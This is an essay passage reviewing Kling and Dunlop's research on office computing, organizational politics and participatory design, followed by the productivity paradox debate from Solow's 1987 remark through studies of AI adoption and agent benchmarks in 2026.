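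The managers who started the project had bypassed some middle managers to work directly with the operators and give them a sense of ownership. When the system succeeded, those middle managers tried to share the credit, and then introduced policies that limited its use. Kling and Dunlop thought the middle managers were protecting their jobs and status, because operators who understood the costs for themselves had less need of their immediate managers. Bypassing the middle managers may have helped the system succeed at first, but it also gave them a reason to resent the system. Including them from the start might have prevented the conflict, or it might have let them stop the project sooner.

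Kling and Dunlop doubted that informating would apply to many other kinds of work, and asked how anyone would informate the job of someone who types legal contracts on a word processor. An employer could show the typist figures for speed and errors, but this would be hard to distinguish from electronic monitoring. A mill operator can change a setting and save money, but a typist has few comparable choices unless the firm lets typists change how it produces contracts. They complained that most writing about informating aimed to inspire managers and did little to establish where the idea applied.

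### Who takes part in design

If a system can shift authority in this way, it matters who designs it. Kling and Dunlop listed several ways to judge an office system, including whether people use it routinely, how much money it saves, what new services it provides, and whether it makes work more interesting or flexible. They did not expect any system to do well on all of these. Designers must therefore decide whose priorities come first, and they can't do that with technical knowledge alone.

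They also thought that designers needed to understand offices better. Jan Mouritsen and Niels Bjørn-Andersen had argued in 1991 that designers should think of users as reflective people who may not work as the designers expect. For instance, someone with a flexible but slow database might also keep notes stuck to the terminal. Researchers disagreed about what designers should study instead of mathematics. Pelle Ehn took architecture as his model, while Kling preferred urban planning because planners must accommodate people who live in very different ways.

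The most direct remedy was to put users on the design team. Kling and Dunlop thought only a fraction of organizations in the United States did this effectively. Norwegian law required employers to tell unionized workers about new systems early in the planning and to give them places on design committees. This gave workers more of a voice, but those with little technical training could still be outmatched by the managers and technologists who dominated the discussion.

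Users could participate in design most easily when there were few of them, perhaps fewer than 50. An airline reservation system, a police database or a system for paying social benefits may have thousands of users, and a few representatives can't know how all of them work. Different offices may also want incompatible things. *The Computerization of Work* describes a later study by Clement and Halonen of a large utility company, where users wanted a separate version of a system for each office so that they would not have to memorize codes, while the information systems staff wanted one standard version that they could maintain. Both requests were reasonable, and adding more representatives would not have made them compatible. Kling and Dunlop accepted that participation would not solve every problem in large systems, but they thought some participation was better than none.

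### Rational and natural systems

In his 1996 chapter, Kling connected such conflicts to two models of organizations from sociology. In a rational systems model, an organization has clear goals, divides the work into specialized jobs and procedures, and is mainly concerned with efficiency. In a natural systems model, people also get work done through friendships, status and informal influence. Goals may be unclear, resources may be short, and groups may protect their own interests even at the expense of others.

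Kling's chapter on schools shows why the choice of model matters in practice. Henry Becker estimated that using computers well for collaborative teaching would cost about $1,950 per student each year, including about $1,400 for additional staff. He believed that schools could do it if reformers faced the full cost. Steven Hodas thought that the new methods threatened teachers' expertise, and with it their sometimes shaky authority in the classroom. Enough money for equipment and support should bring the technology into use if Becker is right, but many teachers would resist even a fully funded program if Hodas is right.

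Kling applied the same contrast to Lotus Notes. The *Fortune* journalist David Kirkpatrick had written that groupware spread power so widely that it understandably distressed people near the top of a company. Orlikowski found that the most senior people at the firm she studied were more willing to use Notes than the consultants below them. The senior people already had security and a share in the firm's profits, so they had less to lose by sharing what they knew.

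This result favors the natural systems model, which Kling plainly preferred. The consultants had a clear goal, promotion, and pursued it sensibly, but it was a mistake to assume that they shared the firm's goal.

### Can "it depends" predict anything?

A critic could accept all these cases and still find the general argument unsatisfying, because a researcher can credit good support when a system succeeds and blame office politics when it fails. In *Computer-Mediated Work*, for example, Bikson, Stasz and Mankin (1985) attributed one company's success to its organization, its technology and its program for introducing the system. All three may well have mattered, but one can't tell from a single success which were necessary.

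Later work in social informatics is open to the same complaint. *The Computerization of Work* calls the field a set of "orienting principles", not a theory or a method. Hardly any result could contradict one of its general findings, that computers often have paradoxical and unintended effects. Another example in the chapter supports a more definite claim, that new systems reinforce the existing distribution of power. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency gave most of its computing resources to civil defense, which was the administration's priority at the time, and left its disaster planners short. As a generalization, this claim can be false, and it would have been false in the paper mill until the middle managers intervened.

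The best reply from Kling's own work is the survey of 38 groups, which shows that the argument has some content because it can lead to a mistaken prediction. Lepore and colleagues stated six hypotheses about how the way a group had introduced computers would affect its members, and the results supported five. The sixth was that top-down groups would have better training and support, but the two kinds of group had similar scores. The researchers then proposed that support improves with the time since a group first got computers, which they could test with later data. The survey was not a wholly independent test of the hypotheses, because the researchers had formed some of their expectations while interviewing people in the same groups.

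The work on groupware also suggests that, before buying software, a firm could ask whether its staff compete with one another for promotion, whether they can charge for time spent sharing information, and whether those who do the extra work will benefit from it. If all the answers are unfavorable and Orlikowski's argument is right, staff will share little, however good the software is.

Outcomes are much harder to predict when conditions conflict. At the paper mill, operators had useful information and the authority to experiment, but their immediate managers had reason to object. Kling and Dunlop identify both pressures but don't say which will prevail, or how soon.

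In the 1989 survey, professionals usually chose their own computers, while clerks usually had theirs chosen for them. If that pattern is general, the outcome depends on organizational arrangements, which in turn depend largely on status. That would partly support Mowshowitz's bleak forecast for clerical work. But even the top-down groups with poor support did not report, on average, that computers had made their jobs less rewarding. This may reflect the employers studied, since the three organizations that supplied 25 of the 38 groups were, by the researchers' own description, especially good places to work.

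## The productivity paradox from 1987 to 2026

During Kling and Dunlop's disputes about worklife, economists were arguing about whether computers paid for themselves. The economist Robert Solow wrote in a July 1987 book review, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Paul David (2000) writes in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* that this offhand remark became the leading economic puzzle of the period almost overnight.

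Kling took the figures for average yearly growth in U.S. output per hour of labor in his 1996 chapter from a National Research Council report.

| Sector | 1948–73 | 1973–89 |
|---|---|---|
| All business | 2.9% | 1.1% |
| Services | 2.5% | 0.7% |
| Finance and real estate | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Communications | 5.2% | 4.6% |
| Manufacturing | 2.9% | 2.8% |
| Farming | 4.6% | 2.0% |

US service companies spent more than $750 billion on computer and communications hardware during the 1980s. Kling wrote that their productivity grew by only 0.7% a year in that decade, although the figure covers 1973 to 1989. The slip probably matters little, because the economist Stephen Roach found the same growth rate for white-collar productivity in services between 1982 and 1987 (Attewell 1994, *Information Technology and the Productivity Paradox*).

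The slowdown in productivity growth began around 1973, years before firms bought desktop computers, and it more than halved growth in farming. Computers therefore can't have caused most of it, and the puzzle is why so much spending on them failed to reverse it. Heavy spending didn't always go with poor growth. By Roach's count, information technology made up 53% of the capital stock in communications, where productivity kept growing quickly. It made up 38% in insurance, part of a sector where productivity had almost stopped growing.

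### What counts as a gain

Productivity is output divided by the inputs used to produce it, such as labor, equipment and supplies. The table includes only labor as an input. Economists also calculate total factor productivity, which includes both labor and equipment, because a firm can raise output per hour of labor by buying machines that cost more than they save.

Kling gave the example of an office assistant who earns $6 an hour and prints ten short letters a week. A $2,000 laser printer would save her about ten minutes a week, worth $50 a year, so it would take 40 years to pay for itself. She would feel more productive, but each letter would cost more to produce.

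He also compared a clerk paid $20,000 a year with an executive paid $100,000, each given $10,000 of computer equipment. Over three years the clerk costs $60,000, so she must become about 17% more productive to cover the cost of the equipment (Kling rounds this to 15%, or six hours a week). The executive costs $300,000 and needs a gain of only about 3%. Kling concluded that the burden of raising productivity usually falls on the worst-paid workers. The calculation assumes that the firm can use the time saved, either by giving the clerk other useful work or by paying for fewer hours.

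Kling applied the term "productivity paradox" only to sectors and whole economies. He thought a firm or application could do well while the national figures stayed flat. Attewell also applied the term to firms, a stronger claim that proved harder to defend.

### Brynjolfsson's four explanations

Computers may have been too small a part of the economy to affect the national figures. Brynjolfsson (1993), in *The Productivity Paradox of Information Technology*, estimated that the stock of information technology was worth about 10% of a year's national output. If it earned 20% a year, it would raise output by 2%. But the country had taken about 30 years to build up that stock, so it would have added less than 0.1 percentage points a year to growth. Growth in business productivity had fallen by 1.8 percentage points, far more than computers could be expected to make up, however well firms used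 them.

That still left many studies of firms and industries that had found little or no return. Brynjolfsson sorted the explanations for these findings into mismeasurement, lags, redistribution and mismanagement.

The mismeasurement explanation is that computers produced benefits that the statistics missed. For example, cash machines let customers withdraw money at midnight, but a bank's measured output can fall if people then write fewer checks. Brynjolfsson thought such problems might account for "the lion's share" of the gap between expectations and results. But an error of constant size lowers measured growth by the same amount in every period, so only a growing error can explain a slowdown. Industries whose output is hard to measure grew from about 50% of private output in 1947–69 to 60% in 1969–90, but David reports a calculation that this shift explained less than 12% of the slowdown.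 He thought the faster turnover of new products might have made the errors worse, but nobody had measured by how much.

A lag occurs when firms pay for a system now but benefit only once people have learned to use it. Brynjolfsson and several colleagues found that the strongest effects on organizations came two to three years after the investment.

Redistribution means that one firm gains at another's expense. Attewell gives the example of American Hospital Supply, which put ordering terminals in its customers' purchasing departments. Between 1974 and 1984 its sales rose from $915 million to $3.4 billion and its net earnings more than quintupled, yet operating expenses stayed at 25% of sales. He took this to mean that the company had won customers without becoming more efficient. The ratio is weak evidence for that, because it would also have stayed flat if the company had cut its costs and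 lowered its prices to match. Any time the hospitals saved on ordering would not appear in the company's accounts.

According to the mismanagement explanation, managers bought systems their firms didn't need or laid new systems over old procedures. This fits Kling and Dunlop's view that results depend on organizational arrangements. The lag explanation also fits their view if the delay comes from reorganizing work, but not if firms are just waiting for better machines. The mismeasurement explanation competes with their view, since with better statistics there might be no shortfall for bad organization to explain. The redistribution explanation is mostly about competition between firms rather than how each firm arranges its work.

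### How offices used up the gains

Kling's 1996 anthology included an essay by the economist Martin Neal Baily, who asked why firms still had as many secretaries as before if computers were so good. As Kling summarizes him, Baily accepted that computers often did things better. An author could easily revise a manuscript forty times, and an analyst could report finer detail more often, but it was hard to say what these improvements were worth.

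Attewell studied firms in the New York area, where managers described 489 computer applications, such as systems for processing orders or paying bills. They reported that output per worker had risen by 78% on average compared with the previous technology, but that the volume of work had risen by 76%. At those rates, a firm where ten people used to produce 100 reports would now produce 176 and still need almost all ten people.

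If customers pay for the extra 76 reports, productivity has risen a great deal. Attewell's argument holds only if much of the new work is internal paperwork that adds little to sales, and the two percentages don't establish that. He finds further support in Brian Pentland's study of more than a thousand tax auditors with laptops. The auditors believed computers improved the quality of their work, but the case files showed no improvement. None of the software features was associated with faster work, and several were associated with slower work.

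Attewell also argued that managers wanted more information than they could use. In several experiments, managers and business students who tested alternatives on a spreadsheet made no better decisions than those who worked without one, but were convinced their decisions were better. The number of managers in the United States rose from 7.3 million in 1972 to 14.2 million in 1988, and he attributed part of the increase to running information systems and studying their output. A change in the official classification of occupations makes the two figures hard to compare exactly.

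Gimlin and Rule (1996), in *Computing and Social Change*, returned to New York businesses from a project that Rule had begun with Attewell, so their evidence is not fully independent of Attewell's. Interviewers visited 184 establishments in 1985–87 and reached 97 of them again in 1993–94. None of the 97 had reduced its number of computer applications. Yet the extent of an establishment's computing barely improved predictions of its number of employees or its sales per employee. Gimlin and Rule concluded that owners weren't really weighing costs against benefits. They preferred Kling and Iacono's idea of a "computerization movement", in which enthusiasm for computers spreads whether or not they are profitable.

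That claim goes further than the data allow. The analyses covered fewer than 80 establishments, and the researchers counted the kinds of work done by computer, so a little word processing could count as much as a system that ran the whole business. Some owners had clearly compared the costs with the savings. One grocery wholesaler spent about $60,000 on hand-held computers for its sales staff and new office equipment, plus $1,000 a month for maintenance, and eliminated three of its five order clerk jobs.

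### The precedent of electric motors

John King, another contributor to Kling's anthology, accepted much of Attewell's account but was more hopeful. Kling reports King's argument that a major technology brings benefits only when people know how to apply it and have fully replaced the old way of working. Until then, a firm pays for learning and often runs two systems at once.

King built on David's history of electric power in factories. A steam-powered factory had to place its machines where shafts and belts could reach them. An owner who replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts gained little. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then arrange the machines to suit the flow of work, often in a new building. Edison opened central power stations in the early 1880s, but according to David, electric motors supplied only about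 5% of mechanical power in US manufacturing in 1899 and did not pass 50% until the 1920s, when manufacturing productivity surged.

By comparison, computers provided 0.56% of the services of business equipment in 1979 and 13.8% in 1990, so in the late 1980s it was early to be disappointed. David was careful to claim no more than that, and one earlier case can't show that a productivity surge must follow or when it would come.

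King and Attewell both blamed organizations for the poor results of the 1980s, but they expected different things to happen next. Attewell had found that the average application was only three to four years old. He saw no reason to expect the costs of learning to end, since firms kept replacing software their staff had just mastered.

### Tests in firms and in the national figures

When Attewell wrote, evidence against a firm-level paradox was already appearing. In *Is Information Systems Spending Productive*, Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt examined 367 large firms from 1987 to 1991 and found that information systems contributed substantially to output. Their data were newer and covered many more firms than the data behind most of the discouraging studies. In *Computing Productivity* (2003), they followed 527 large US firms from 1987 to 1994. Over one year, computers contributed about as much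 as expected from their cost, but over five to seven years they contributed up to five times as much. King's argument predicts this increase if firms spend those years changing how they work, though the timing alone doesn't show what they changed.

Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2002), in *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor*, examined those changes directly. They combined records of computer equipment from 1987 to 1994 with a 1995–1996 survey of work organization at about 400 large US firms. The survey covered, for example, whether firms used self-managing teams and whether workers decided the pace and method of their jobs. They predicted that computers and reorganization would each be worth more when a firm had both than when it had only one.

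In the 1999 version of the paper, which gives the clearest results, the researchers divided firms at the median for their industry. After allowing for labor and capital, firms with both more computers and more skilled workers produced over 4% more than firms with less of both. Firms with plenty of one and little of the other did worse than firms with little of either. When the researchers looked at teams and decentralized decisions instead of skill, the pattern was similar but weaker. Firms with only computers or only the new practices did slightly better than firms with neither, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

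The survey findings are the best statistical support for the organizational argument. One objection is that rich firms buy more of everything. Spare cash might explain why firms with both computers and skilled staff did well, but not why buying computers without skilled staff was worse than not buying them. However, the survey recorded work practices only once, at the end of the period, so it can't show that reorganizing caused the gains. Unusually good managers might have chosen the right combination and also run their firms better in other ways.

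The national figures improved soon afterward. In the data available to David in 2000, output per hour had grown by 0.83% a year from 1988 to 1996, even slower than in the previous 16 years. In later official data, it grew by nearly 3% a year between 1995 and 2004. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel (2000), in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, attributed about two-thirds of the initial acceleration to information technology. Their estimate included efficiency gains from both making and using computers, but only the gains from use are relevant to Kling's question. The revival is evidence against Attewell's expectation that constant change would keep absorbing the gains. But it lasted only about a decade, after which growth fell to roughly half its 1995–2004 rate.

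In *Return of the Solow Paradox?* (2014), Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and colleagues challenged the optimistic reading. They compared US manufacturing industries from 1980 to 2009 by how heavily each had invested in computers. Once they left out the industries that make computers, they found little sign that heavy users had raised productivity faster, particularly after the late 1990s. Where output per worker rose faster, it was because employment had fallen more quickly than output. Falling output is odd if computers were cutting costs, since cheaper production should let an industry sell more.

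This is a serious problem for the view that the paradox ended in the 1990s, but less so for the finding about reorganized firms, because an industry's average can hide differences between the few firms that combined computers with new ways of working and the many that didn't. The comparison also covers only manufacturing, where productivity growth had barely slowed. Still, if reorganization helps firms as much as Bresnahan and his colleagues found, more firms should have adopted it over 20 years, eventually raising the industry averages.

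### The same question about AI

The spread of language models has revived Solow's puzzle. In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Ivan Yotzov and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms used AI, but more than 80% reported that it had not affected their employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. These figures are managers' impressions, and managers in Attewell's study reported large gains from single applications that brought little overall benefit to the firm.

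Official figures show respectable productivity growth but no surge. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, at the low end of the range of growth rates over the past two years. That is well above the rate of the early 1990s but below that of 1995 to 2004. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centers had so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% with the accompanying stock market boom. He called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". As in the 1990s, building the equipment can make an economy grow before anyone has shown how it affects the firms that use it.

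In *The Missing Quadrant in Responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make an argument close to King's. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think human and organizational change will do more to set the pace of its effects. The survey of executives and the long delay before electric motors raised productivity are both consistent with this. The survey is also consistent with the simpler explanation that, for most of those three years, AI wasn't good enough to do much of the work.

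The best evidence for that explanation is how fast AI has improved at doing whole pieces of work. The assistant in Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's customer-support study only suggested replies for a person to use. The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2. A client that buys a finished design or report has to change very little about its own organization, so if this improvement continues, the productivity gains could arrive much faster than they did with office computers.

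At a success rate of 41.3%, most projects still fall short, and somebody has to specify the work and notice which results are bad. An established firm may take years to decide who should do that and how to pay them. A new firm could arrange its work around AI from the start, as the owners of new factories did with electric motors, and take customers from firms that were slower to change.
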